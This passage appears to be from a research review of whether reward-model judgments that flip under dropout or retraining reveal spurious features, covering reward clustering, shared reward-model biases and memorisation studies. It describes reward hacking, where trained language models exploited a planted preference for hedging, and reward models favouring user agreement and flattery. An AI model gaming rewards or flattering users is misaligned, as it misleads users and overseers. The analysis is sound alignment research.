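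Only five models clearly favoured options with more points. Solar and Mistral did so consistently, and their preference persisted under dropout. Gemma and Llama-2 had similar preferences, but dropout tended to weaken them. Phi-2 tended to choose high-scoring options as "best" but did not consistently choose low-scoring ones as "worst". Solar began from Mistral's weights, so the two stable models are not independent cases.

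Roberts and colleagues then tested the first four models on a dilemma about sharing an air conditioner. Solar, Mistral and Llama-2 strongly favoured cooperation, while the copies of Gemma were undecided. When a life-support system replaced the air conditioner, all four leaned towards self-interest. The experiment shows that two models can express the same preference but differ in how well it withstands dropout. It does not compare preferences with factual answers.

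### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare value judgments and factual judgments in the same reward model at matched margins. Judgments with small margins flip more easily, so without matching, value judgments could look more fragile than factual ones just because their margins were smaller.

The nearest evidence from reward models is mixed. Across the output layers that Banerjee and colleagues trained in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, margins varied much more on safety prompts than on reasoning prompts, but less than on ordinary chat. In Melikidze and colleagues' retraining runs, accuracy varied more between seeds on safety than on factual questions. Neither comparison used judgments with matched margins. Banerjee and colleagues' training data also combined eight public collections, so some kinds of judgment may have had far more examples than others.

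Christian and colleagues asked only about values, so their results don't show whether judgments about facts depend less on the starting model. Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models would presumably both score "Paris" above "Rome" as the capital of France. On less familiar facts, their scores might differ as much as they do on love and freedom.

A direct test would sort factual and value pairs into narrow bands by margin and count the flips in each band under the same weight changes. The answers in the value pairs would need to differ in wording about as much as those in the factual pairs. Two factual answers may differ by a single name, in which case their gradients mostly cancel, while two answers to a moral question may have hardly a sentence in common. Researchers would also need to record how much raters disagreed about each pair. They would need to repeat the count with another starting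 model, because value judgments could flip as often as factual ones under noise but more often when the starting model changes.

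## Can dropout separate real reward differences from accidental ones?

The closest existing test of the proposal uses weight noise to decide which of a reward model's judgments to ignore. Viswanathan and colleagues scored responses with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units on each pass, and used the variation in the scores to decide which responses to treat as equally good. They then trained language models on the simplified scores. If judgments that depend on accidents of the weights harm training, ignoring them should produce better language models. Training often went better, but it is doubtful that dropout was the reason.

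### Oversensitive reward models

A reward model is oversensitive if it gives clearly different scores to equally good responses. Standard tests seldom detect this, because they ask only whether the better response scored higher. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore use two measures, both with a tolerance ε below which a gap between scores counts as a tie:

- Discriminative ability is the share of unequal pairs in which the better response scores higher by more than ε.
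- Specificity is the share of equally good pairs whose scores lie within ε of each other.

A model that gave every response the same score would have perfect specificity and no discriminative ability.

Their example is a request to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner. A public reward model called ArmoRM gave these scores to eight names.

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | 0.084 |
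| Simona Halep | yes | 0.074 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | 0.042 |
| Jack Sock | no | 0.035 |
| Robert Farah | yes | 0.032 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | 0.031 |
| Martina Hingis | no | 0.031 |

Twelve pairs combine a correct name with a wrong one. With ε set to 0.008, the correct name scores higher by more than ε in seven of them, so discriminative ability is 58%. In sixteen pairs, the two names are equally good (fifteen pairs have two correct names and one has two wrong ones). Only three of those pairs have scores within ε of each other, so specificity is 19%.

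A reward model can be perfectly accurate and still oversensitive. Suppose wrong answers score between −5 and 5 and correct ones between 5 and 15, depending on quirks of wording. Every correct answer outscores every wrong one, but two correct answers can differ by almost 10 points. Rounding wrong answers to 0 and correct ones to 1, with the threshold at 5, removes the differences due to wording and still separates correct answers from wrong ones. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that in this idealised case, the average of the two measures is 100% after rounding but at most 83% for the original scores, whatever the tolerance. The proof assumes that the threshold is in the right place, and it doesn't involve weight noise.

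Small score differences matter because a common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), rescales them. It subtracts the average score for a group of responses to the same prompt from each response's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group has two responses with scores of 5.0 and 5.1, the results are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 5 and 9. An accidental preference between two good answers can therefore affect the language model's training as much as a real difference in quality. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that this may be why some reward models that imitate human preferences almost perfectly are bad at guiding training.

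### From dropout to whole-number rewards

Their remedy, reward clustering, scores each response four times with a dropout rate of 2%. The spread of those four scores gives a standard deviation, σ, for each response. For two responses with margin m, the method estimates the probability that their scores lie within a chosen distance Δ of each other:

P(gap below Δ) = Φ((Δ − m)/S) − Φ((−Δ − m)/S), where S = √(σ² of A + σ² of B)

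It then groups the responses into clusters so that this probability is above a cut-off p* for every pair within a cluster. Finally, it ranks the clusters by average score and gives each response its cluster's rank as a whole-number reward. Viswanathan and colleagues chose Δ and p* using 13 prompts that they wrote and labelled themselves. They used Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8 for two Skywork reward models, Δ = 5 and p* = 0.6 for GRM, and Δ = 0.08 and p* = 0.8 for ArmoRM, whose scores cover a much smaller range.

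Skywork V1 scored Djokovic 6.9 points above Hsieh. If σ is 2 for both scores (an invented figure), S is 2.83 and the probability is Φ(1.10), or 86%. That is above 80%, so the two names can share a cluster and earn the same reward. If σ is 3 for both, the probability falls to 77% and the method keeps the names in separate clusters.

More noise makes the judgment more fragile, but here it turns a tie into a difference, which is the opposite of what the proposal would suggest. The same happens with other invented values, for Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8.

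| Margin | σ of each score | Flip probability | Probability of a gap below 10 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 2 | 0.7% | 86% | tie |
| 6.9 | 3 | 5% | 77% | difference |
| 1 | 8 | 46% | 62% | difference |
| 12 | 1 | almost 0 | 8% | difference |

The method preserves the judgment in the third row, even though it is nearly a coin toss, because p* is above 50%. When the margin is Δ or more, the probability of a gap below Δ can't exceed 50%, however noisy the scores are, so the pair never ties. When the margin is below Δ, a noiseless pair always ties, but noise can undo the tie. For a single pair, then, dropout can only remove ties that a plain threshold on the margin would make. In a larger group, separating one pair may let a response join a different cluster, so noise can create a tie indirectly, but only between responses whose margin is already below Δ.

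### Questions with several right answers

Viswanathan and colleagues first tried the method on the 102 Ties prompts that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wrote for *RewardBench 2*, where retraining with new seeds had changed scores so much. A typical prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. For each prompt, the tolerance ε was 10% of the spread of scores. The table gives the results, in per cent, before and after clustering.

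| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average of the two | Benchmark's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 70.8 → 74.9 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.7 → 73.2 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 69.2 → 80.6 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 70.7 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

Specificity rose for all four models, and so did the average of the two measures. GRM gained most, but it also lost the most discriminative ability. After clustering, it failed to separate the right answer from the wrong one in about one in six pairs, up from one in 33.

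The benchmark's own score fell for every model after clustering. Most of that score depends on whether every correct answer beats every wrong one, so a model fails the whole prompt if it ties even one correct answer with a wrong one. GRM passed this part on 83% of prompts before clustering and 35% after. The rest of the score depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones, and three of the four models improved on this part. Whether clustering helped overall depends on how much harm a tie between a correct and a wrong answer does. Malik and colleagues wanted a clear preference for correct answers, and by that standard clustering made the models worse.

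ArmoRM's Wimbledon scores show how such ties arise. The widest gap between any two names is 0.053, below that model's Δ of 0.08. Unless dropout changed the scores a lot, all eight names, including the two wrong ones, would get the same reward.

Coarser scores raise specificity almost automatically, so it helps to compare clustering with a cruder split of each prompt's responses at the median score. The median split gave all four models a specificity of about 60%, but lowered discriminative ability to about 67%. Clustering did better on both measures for GRM, so where the scores are divided clearly matters. But grouping the ordinary scores, without dropout, would also tend to divide them at the gaps between clusters.

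### A planted preference for hedging

The next experiment tested whether clustering could keep a language model from exploiting a known flaw. Viswanathan and colleagues took instructions that a program can check and collected correct and wrong responses from a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Some responses of each kind were confident, and others were hedged with words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Most of the training pairs taught the reward models to prefer a correct response to a wrong one in the same style. The rest, which made up 10% of the pairs for one reward model and 20% for another, taught them to prefer a hedged response to a confident one when both were correct or both were wrong.

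They then trained language models against each reward model, three times per setting. With 20% hedging pairs and ordinary scores, the language models got better at following instructions, then worse as they learned to hedge. By step 112, one was attaching "possibly" to almost every claim. With 10%, performance also declined, but the models didn't obviously hedge too much. Clustering reduced the hedging and preserved the ability to follow instructions. A simpler remedy, clipping the most extreme 20% of scores, worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%.

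The planted flaw is the opposite of the one Fein and colleagues found in leading reward models, which often failed to recognise a correct answer that opened with an admission of doubt. More importantly for the proposal, the training data rewarded hedging consistently. The flaw is therefore a structural failure in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, rather than an accident of the weights, and should appear under any seed.

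Clustering probably worked because the preference for hedging was small compared with the preference for correct answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 12 points more than a wrong one, and hedging adds 3. With Δ at 10 and little noise, two correct answers tie whether or not they hedge, so hedging earns no extra reward in training, while correct and wrong answers in the same style still get different rewards. If hedging added 12 points, clustering would preserve that preference too. The experiment is good evidence that ignoring small margins can limit reward hacking, but it provides little evidence about ignoring fragile margins.

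### Training with real reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues also trained the same Llama model against the four public reward models, using both ordinary and clustered scores. Half the prompts were checkable tasks and half were real conversations with chatbots. They used two penalties for drifting from the starting model, ran each setting with three seeds, and tested the results on instruction-following and two sets of mathematics problems. Clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in ten of the 24 comparisons, and they count the other fourteen as no significant change.

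The scores on MATH, the harder set of mathematics problems, give a more mixed picture. The Llama model scored 47.2% before this training.

| Reward model | Weak penalty, ordinary | Weak penalty, clustered | Strong penalty, ordinary | Strong penalty, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
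| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

The largest gains came with ArmoRM, where ordinary training had ruined the language model's performance in mathematics. Clustering undid most of the damage under the strong penalty, though the model still scored slightly below the untrained one. With Skywork V2 and the strong penalty, the average fell by 18 points. One of the three runs had begun answering the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question, which also happened in ordinary training. The standard deviation in that setting was 28 points, so the fall does not count as significant. With three runs per setting, "no regressions" is a weak claim. The gains with GRM and ArmoRM are still large enough to take seriously, and the method increased training time by only about 15%.

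Clustering doesn't help when a reward model is badly wrong about a single response. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scored 8, while a wordy one full of buzzwords scored 20. The average for the group of four was 9, so GRPO gave the good answer −0.15 and the wordy one +1.66. Those figures imply that the other two responses scored about 5 and 3. With Δ at 10 and little dropout noise, the wordy answer would get its own cluster and the other three would tie. GRPO would then give the wordy answer +1.73 and the good one −0.58, which is worse than before. Even if dropout showed that the score of 20 was very unreliable, the formula would not treat it as tied with an 8.

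### What dropout contributed

If the results depended on the noise estimates, more accurate estimates should improve them. A standard deviation calculated from four scores is typically wrong by about 40%, and one from twelve scores by about 20%. But when Viswanathan and colleagues ran Skywork V1 on the Ties prompts with three, four, eight and twelve dropout passes, the average of the two measures stayed between 70.7% and 70.9%. We would expect this if the results depended almost entirely on Δ. Ordinary scores give nearly the same average, 70.8%. The paper's main results give 74.9% for the same model with four passes, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

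Averaging the four dropout scores without clustering did not help either. The average of the two measures stayed about the same for three reward models and fell by 6 points for GRM.

The formula for S also leaves out the covariance between the two scores. Suppose σ is 3 for both Djokovic and Hsieh, and their scores have a correlation of 0.9. The standard deviation of the margin is then 1.3, not 4.2, and the probability of a gap below 10 rises from 77% to 99%, so the two names now tie. Including the covariance would therefore bring the method closer to a plain threshold at Δ wherever scores are strongly correlated, as they were across Banerjee and colleagues' output layers on reasoning prompts.

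This shortcut is common. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways to estimate uncertainty in reward models, gives each response its own range of plausible scores and finds the largest plausible margin by subtracting the bottom of one range from the top of the other. That amounts to assuming the two scores always move in opposite directions, which would put the standard deviation in the example at 6.

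The theory behind Monte Carlo dropout assumes that the network was trained with dropout, but developers usually train reward models without it. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge this and call their estimate useful but inexact. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) studied the same practice in networks that predict quantities, such as the size of a crowd, and found that dropout added after training can compete with the standard method only if researchers rescale the resulting uncertainty properly. The scale matters for reward clustering, since doubling σ from 2 to 4 would separate Djokovic from Hsieh. It wouldn't affect a ranking of judgments by fragility, because multiplying every σ by the same number leaves the order unchanged.

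To credit weight noise with the improvement, researchers would need to compare reward clustering with the same procedure without dropout, where responses tie whenever their margin is below Δ. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include that comparison. The closest result is the row for ordinary scores on the Ties prompts, which counts gaps below 10% of the spread as ties, but that threshold differs from clustering's Δ and nobody trained a language model with it. The missing comparison would only require setting every σ to zero and choosing Δ again on the same 13 prompts. A fairer test of the proposal would also include a version that ties two responses when the flip probability is close to 50%, so that it discards the fragile judgments.

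## Do fragile judgments rest on spurious features?

Some reward model judgments that depend on spurious features are fragile, so people could find those features by looking for flips. But several of the best-documented biases in reward models seem to be structural failures in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, which appear under every seed, so this search could miss them.

### Two features that always agree

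Suppose a reward model scores responses on only two features:

score = a × quality + b × length

In every training pair, one response is one unit better and one unit longer than the other. The margin between them is a + b, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights. If labellers choose the better response 88% of the time, training brings the sum to about 2. That weight could be all on quality, all on length, or split between them, and the model would be equally accurate on held-out pairs of the same kind.

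The features conflict when one response in a pair is better by one unit and the other is longer by one unit. The better response's margin is then a − b. Retraining with many seeds could have several outcomes.

| Weight on quality | Margin of the better response | Runs that prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 2 | −2 to 2 | half |
| Never above 0.4 | −1.2 or lower | none |
| Never below 1.6 | 1.2 or higher | all |

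With an even spread, the judgment is as fragile as it can be. If every run gives length a weight of at least 1.6, the same judgment never flips and is always wrong. Counting flips cannot distinguish this case from the one in which every run is right. Fragility is therefore a sign of a conflict that training left unresolved, but a shortcut that every run adopts does not make the judgment fragile.

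Training runs can agree even when the data don't determine which feature the model should use. Suppose the network's internal state represents length twice as strongly as quality. If the output weights start near zero, each training step changes the weight for length twice as much as the weight for quality, and the weight for length then multiplies a number twice as large. Length ends up with four times the influence of quality (1.6 against 0.4), whatever the seed.

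The Laplace approximation can detect a conflict that retraining misses. Changing the sum of the quality and length weights raises the loss on the training pairs, but shifting weight between the two does not. With the prior term λ set to 1, the approximation gives the conflicting pair a flip probability of about 25%, although no seed flips it. But this probability falls to 2% if λ is 10. For a given λ, it would also be the same if every run had favoured quality instead.

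Testing on data similar to the training data can even favour models that rely on a spurious feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) studies simple models that learn a genuine feature and a spurious one together. When the spurious feature was easier to learn, the models relied on it more and had a lower loss on new data from the same distribution. A Rashomon set chosen by held-out performance may therefore exclude some models that ignore the spurious feature.

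### Simple cues win

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested which cue a network adopts when several are equally good. The networks trained on images of simple shapes in three classes. Each class had its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so any one of these cues was enough to classify every image. The networks then classified images that combined cues from different classes. For example, if small objects had been in one class, triangles in another and blue objects in a third, a network's answer for a small blue triangle would show which cue it used.

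Three kinds of network, each trained ten times with different starting weights, all relied most on colour. Two kinds used it so exclusively that their accuracy on the other cues was no better than chance. The third made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. These rankings varied little from run to run, and removing the top-ranked cue left the others in the same order.

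To see why, Scimeca and colleagues trained networks to use each cue by giving them data in which only that cue predicted the answer. They then measured how the loss on the original images changed around each network's weights. The loss surface was flat and wide around networks trained to use colour, but formed a narrow valley around those trained to use orientation. The pattern was the same but milder in the face data.

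Next, they moved each network's weights by increasing distances and resumed training on the images in which all cues agreed. Colour networks went back to using colour even after large moves. The other networks relied more on colour as the distance grew, and orientation networks made this shift at the shortest distances. Along a path of near-zero loss from a colour network to an orientation network, colour determined the answers until close to the orientation end.

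Their explanation is that simple rules take up more of weight space. They estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest network that could learn it with under 1% error on the training images. Colour took about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, and no network they tried fully learned it. The underlying theory puts a ceiling on the probability that randomly chosen weights produce a function f:

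P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b)

Here K is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. If a is 1, a function that takes ten more bits to describe has a ceiling about 1,000 times lower.

These results count against the hypothesis that fragile judgments are the spurious ones. If reward models behave the same way, judgments based on length will withstand noise and retraining better than judgments based on quality, and people who review only the fragile judgments will miss the ones based on length. However, these were image models, and colour was as valid a cue as orientation. The researchers also measured the flatness of the loss over a whole dataset instead of the margins of individual judgments, and that flatness changes when the weights are rescaled.

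The link between volume and simplicity extends beyond this experiment. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) argues that simple functions occupy far more of weight space than complex ones, but that whether a function generalises well depends on the data it is later used on. On this view, stability under weight changes is evidence that a rule is simple, but not that it is right. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) extends simplicity bias to transformers, the type of network behind language models. A model's loss drops once it can predict a text from a familiar phrase or template, even if it has not learned anything deeper.

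With more data, a model can abandon a shortcut for a better rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which the model favors the rule that minimizes the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to encode the data using it. Suppose a rule based on quality takes 1,000 more bits to describe than one based on length, but saves an average of 0.02 bits per preference pair because it also handles the few pairs in which the two conflict. The quality rule then gives the shorter total after 50,000 pairs. If training runs with different seeds switch rules at slightly different times, we would expect judgments on the conflicting pairs to be most fragile near that point. With much more data they would be stable and right, but they would also be stable with much less data, when the model still gets them wrong.

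The theory also predicts that limiting the data can sometimes help, because a model with enough data can learn complex cues that happen to work in the training environment but fail elsewhere.

A shortcut may remain in the weights even after the model has learned a more reliable feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on artificial data with a core feature that always gave the right answer and a simpler spurious one that usually did. Separate groups of units learned the two features. The core feature generally took longer to learn when the spurious one was simpler. The network retained the spurious feature even after fully learning the core one, and retraining the last layer on balanced data helped mainly by shrinking the weights attached to the spurious units. If a reward model similarly learned quality and length in separate units, dropout could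 flip a correct judgment by disabling the quality units while leaving the length units active. The judgment would be fragile despite being based on quality, and the flip would reveal that the model still had the length shortcut.

### Memorised examples and rare facts

Spurious features are not always simple. For example, a model can memorise a labeller's mistake through details that matter only in that one training example. Researchers have often found that the loss is sharply curved around memorised examples.

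Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found that the pattern reverses when the curvature is averaged over many examples. Suppose a model memorises 1,000 examples, and each has a curvature of 1,000 in a direction of its own. The average curvature in each of those directions is only 1. A direction that all the examples use, with a curvature of 10 for each, has an average curvature of 10. Memorised material therefore tends to be stored in directions that look flat on average.

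Researchers removed the low-curvature parts of three layers in a language model with 7 billion weights. The model had been able to recite almost every passage in two sets of memorised text, but afterwards it could recite only 3.4% of one set and 16.1% of the other. Its other abilities declined by different amounts.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
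| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts recalled from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for naming companies' chief executives, but barely changed for the most common kinds of fact.

In an image classifier, most of the judgments that the same method flipped had been wrong, which is much closer to what the proposal needs. Merullo and colleagues trained the classifier with random labels on 10% of its training images. Before the edit, it gave the memorised label for 81.6% of those images. Afterwards, it did so for 3.5% and gave the true label for 66.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

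The Laplace approximation allows the most movement in low-curvature directions, so it should also mark judgments that depend on them as fragile, while equal noise in every direction might not. But correct answers can also depend on these directions. In one arithmetic problem, the edited language model reasoned exactly as before until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. In a reward model, a sound judgment about medical privacy, for example, could be as fragile as a memorised mistake if it rests on a few hundred preference pairs.

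Sharpness alone is a poor guide to whether a judgment rests on spurious features. *Sharpness-aware Dynamic Anchor Selection for Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) presents a method for sorting images that penalises sharp solutions to suppress spurious features. But Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams found in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) that drawing a tighter boundary between two categories can make a solution sharper even when it generalises perfectly. In their larger experiments, standard techniques for reducing overfitting often produced sharper solutions, sometimes with better accuracy and calibration. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that flat solutions learned from little data may not generalise well. A reward model that draws fine moral distinctions might therefore be sharper than one that applies a crude rule.

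According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the randomness in training typically favours flat regions, but certain uneven patterns of label noise can reverse this. Preference labels are noisy, and probably noisier on some subjects than others.

### When the seed picks the shortcut

The clearest support for linking fragility to spurious features comes from text classifiers. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the seed for the output layer and data order. Some relied on shared words, which would lead a model to infer "The dog was scared by the cat" from "The dog scared the cat". Others took sentence structure into account. The two groups did almost equally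 well on ordinary test sentences, so this case resembles the even spread in the two-feature example. A researcher who compared seeds would find flips on exactly the sentences where the shortcut fails.

Small changes to the weights would probably not reveal judgments that rest on spurious features. The loss rose and then fell along the straight line between a model from the word-matching group and one from the other group, but there was no such barrier between models in the same group. With further training, the models most typical of the word-matching group became more firmly settled in it. A model's group predicted its strategy well, while the sharpness of its solution predicted little. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, likewise concluded that two models without a low-loss line between them rely on different mechanisms. They also found that ordinary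 fine-tuning can leave a model's reliance on a spurious feature in place.

Ramé and colleagues found no such barriers between reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Either the models had all learned similar strategies, or their different strategies were close enough in weight space that noise and dropout could move a model from one to another.

### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for shortcuts in reward models directly. They retrained a reward model with a billion weights on 25 random subsets of each of two preference datasets. Each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and held out for five. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, is

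average probability of the labeller's choice when trained on the pair − average probability when the pair is held out

If the reward model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.9 when trained on the pair and 0.3 when trained without it, the measure is 0.6, and removing the pair flips the judgment.

The reward models generalised well to unseen pairs in which the labeller had preferred the longer or more complex response, but had to memorise the exceptions. In one dataset, the most heavily memorised pairs included some in which the labeller had preferred a very short answer, occasionally a single word. The models also generalised readily to preferences for responses that did what the user asked, but had to memorise preferences for refusals.

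In these cases, the judgment that agrees with the labeller flips and the shortcut is the stable default, which is the reverse of what the simple hypothesis predicts. Retraining with a new seed might not reveal this either, because the exceptions would still be in the training data, but retraining on different subsets of the data would.

Accidents of data collection also influenced what the models memorised. In one dataset, 21 language models had written the responses, and the strongest predictor of memorisation was which model wrote a response. In the other, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from less educated labellers. These labellers' English and choice of topics were similar to everyone else's, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. These are real patterns in the data, so a reward model can learn them under any seed.

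The model assigned middling probabilities to pairs about controversial political topics, whether or not it had trained on them. Verhoeven and colleagues interpret these as cases in which labellers' preferences conflict. Middling probabilities mean small margins, so many of these judgments are probably fragile without depending on any spurious feature.

The study's five held-out runs give only a rough estimate for each pair, and the researchers held out all of a labeller's pairs together, so the effect of a single pair is uncertain. The features are associated with memorisation but may not cause it. A smaller set of runs with a larger model supported the same conclusions.

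### Biases that reward models share

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including three with the same training procedure but different underlying language models. All five penalised hedging and tended to agree with the user. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model could answer correctly, the models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The order of answer options affected every model, and every model's scores correlated weakly with how closely a response matched the style of particular language models. Some biases differed in direction from model to model. For example, the oldest model favoured long answers, while several newer ones favoured short ones.

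Biases that appear across different base models and training data are unlikely to vanish with a new seed, although Fein and colleagues did not test this by retraining any of the models. Comparing an old reward model with a new one could be misleading for length bias, because many judgments would flip even though each model might keep its own bias however many times it was retrained.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases. For length, they took the average difference between the model's internal states for wordy and concise answers. This gave a direction, p, which they then removed from the internal state h before the output layer computed the score. If the output layer is linear, with weights w, and p has length 1, the new score is

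w·(h − (p·h)p) = (w − (w·p)p)·h

The right-hand side is an ordinary reward model with slightly different output weights. The correction greatly reduced the effect of length on judgments about mathematics answers, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Changing one layer was therefore enough to produce a model that has nearly the same accuracy but ranks many length-driven pairs differently. Random noise would be very unlikely to change the weights in that direction. A search for flips can find such a shortcut if someone already suspects what it is.

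The method also worked for hedging and, in several models, for answer position. It failed for agreement with the user because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems.

Slight imbalances in the training data can produce strong biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied four reward models trained on the same preference data. They rewrote responses to make them longer, more list-like, heavier on jargon, more flattering or vaguer, and asked people to judge the same pairs as the models. Averaged over these changes, the reward models and a set of chatbots used as judges disagreed with the majority of people 39.4% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

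In a sample of the training data, labellers chose the response with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where just one response had it. For lists the figure was 65.5%. If nothing else differed between the responses, a Bradley-Terry model would fit these rates with margins of about 0.18 for jargon and 0.64 for lists. Both margins are small, but even 0.18 is enough to decide any pair that is otherwise equal. Such judgments could be both spurious and fragile, which would favour the proposal. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not count flips, but they showed that further training on pairs designed to counter each bias lowered the disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

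A reward model's biases also depend on who supplies the preferences. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) searched for written scoring guides that reproduced the verdicts of two of the company's reward models. The model trained on choices by people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users favoured responses that sounded confident and accepted the user's premise. The model trained on choices by experts in the company's policies penalised invented details and favoured short refusals. The two groups had also seen different prompts and responses, which may explain part of the difference. Retraining either model on the same data with a new seed would probably preserve its preferences, so comparing models trained on different groups' choices could expose a bias that comparing seeds would not.

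Other biases are narrower. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to propose and refine possible biases, and found that one leading reward model often favours responses with redundant spacing or invented content. *DynaCF* (2026) adds stock phrases and formatting to the list of known shortcuts. Preferences for features like redundant spacing seem more likely to vary with the seed than a preference for length, because labellers had little reason to reward those features, but nobody appears to have tested this.

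Shortcuts in the benchmarks make this harder to detect. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches datasets for superficial features that predict the label. In RewardBench 2, the program found that apologetic refusals almost perfectly predicted the right answer on safety prompts, a teacherly opening predicted it in mathematics, and headings predicted it on factual questions. A researcher who used this benchmark to check that an altered reward model still performed well could therefore be testing partly whether the model had kept its shortcuts.

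### When style and value come apart

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used a setup close to the two-feature example. It showed language models a series of choices by an imaginary user in which a value and a style always went together. For example, the user might always prefer a formal AI system that prioritized avoiding harm to an informal one that prioritized justice. The test then swapped the styles, so the model had to predict whether the user would follow the value or the style.

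Nine models, all since superseded, followed the underlying value in only 30% of about 105,000 answers. Individual models ranged from 23% to 40%, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Showing the models 40 examples instead of five made almost no difference. An explicit instruction to follow the underlying value raised the average to 33%, while asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The rate was highest for tradition, at 51%, and well below the average for keeping promises and for self-improvement.

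People recognised the values easily, predicting the matching choice 91% of the time when told which value a user held. But inferring the value from examples is harder, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction. The models also learned from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, so the benchmark measures what language models tend to infer, not what a trained reward model would learn.

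The agreement between models suggests how much a fragility test might miss. Any two models agreed 74% of the time on average. If each had followed the value on an independent 30% of questions, they would have agreed only 58% of the time, so they often chose style over value on the same questions. A simple pattern would fit both figures: the models split evenly on 52% of questions, all followed the style on 44%, and all followed the value on 4%. The real pattern is surely less tidy, and these were different models rather than retrained copies of one. But if reward models trained with different seeds behaved this way, reviewing every contested judgment would still miss the 44% on which all the models followed the style.

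## Does weight sensitivity reveal anything that simpler signals miss?

Measuring weight sensitivity usually takes more computation than checking other signs that a judgment is unreliable. The margin can be calculated directly from the scores, testing a reworded response takes only one more pass through the reward model, and the model already computes its internal states during scoring. The extra computation is justified only if altering the weights identifies doubtful judgments that these signals miss. The evidence so far does not show this, and in one direct comparison, on text-generating models, a method based on internal states did much better than weight noise.

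### Is it just the margin?

In March 2026, Gan and Isola reported that large pretrained models have many specialists close by in weight space, which they called thickets. They made up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, tested each on a small set of examples, and combined the votes of the best 50 on new questions. This often worked as well as standard training methods. If reward models also have specialists nearby, a flip under weight noise could mean that two competent specialists rank the pair differently, which the margin alone would not reveal.

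Part of the improvement was only in formatting. On school mathematics, the 50 copies of a 3-billion-weight model reached 86.7% accuracy. On 12.3% of the questions, they found the right answer where the original model had reasoned wrongly. On another 19.0%, the original's answer was already right and they only corrected its format.

In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues replied with *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They reproduced the gains, then obtained most of them without changing the weights. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and they added random numbers to those scores. Each simulated copy used its own list of random numbers throughout every answer. They kept the selection and voting the same. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for a 7-billion-weight model.

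| Task | Original model | Noise in the weights | Noise in the outputs | Repeated sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| School mathematics | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
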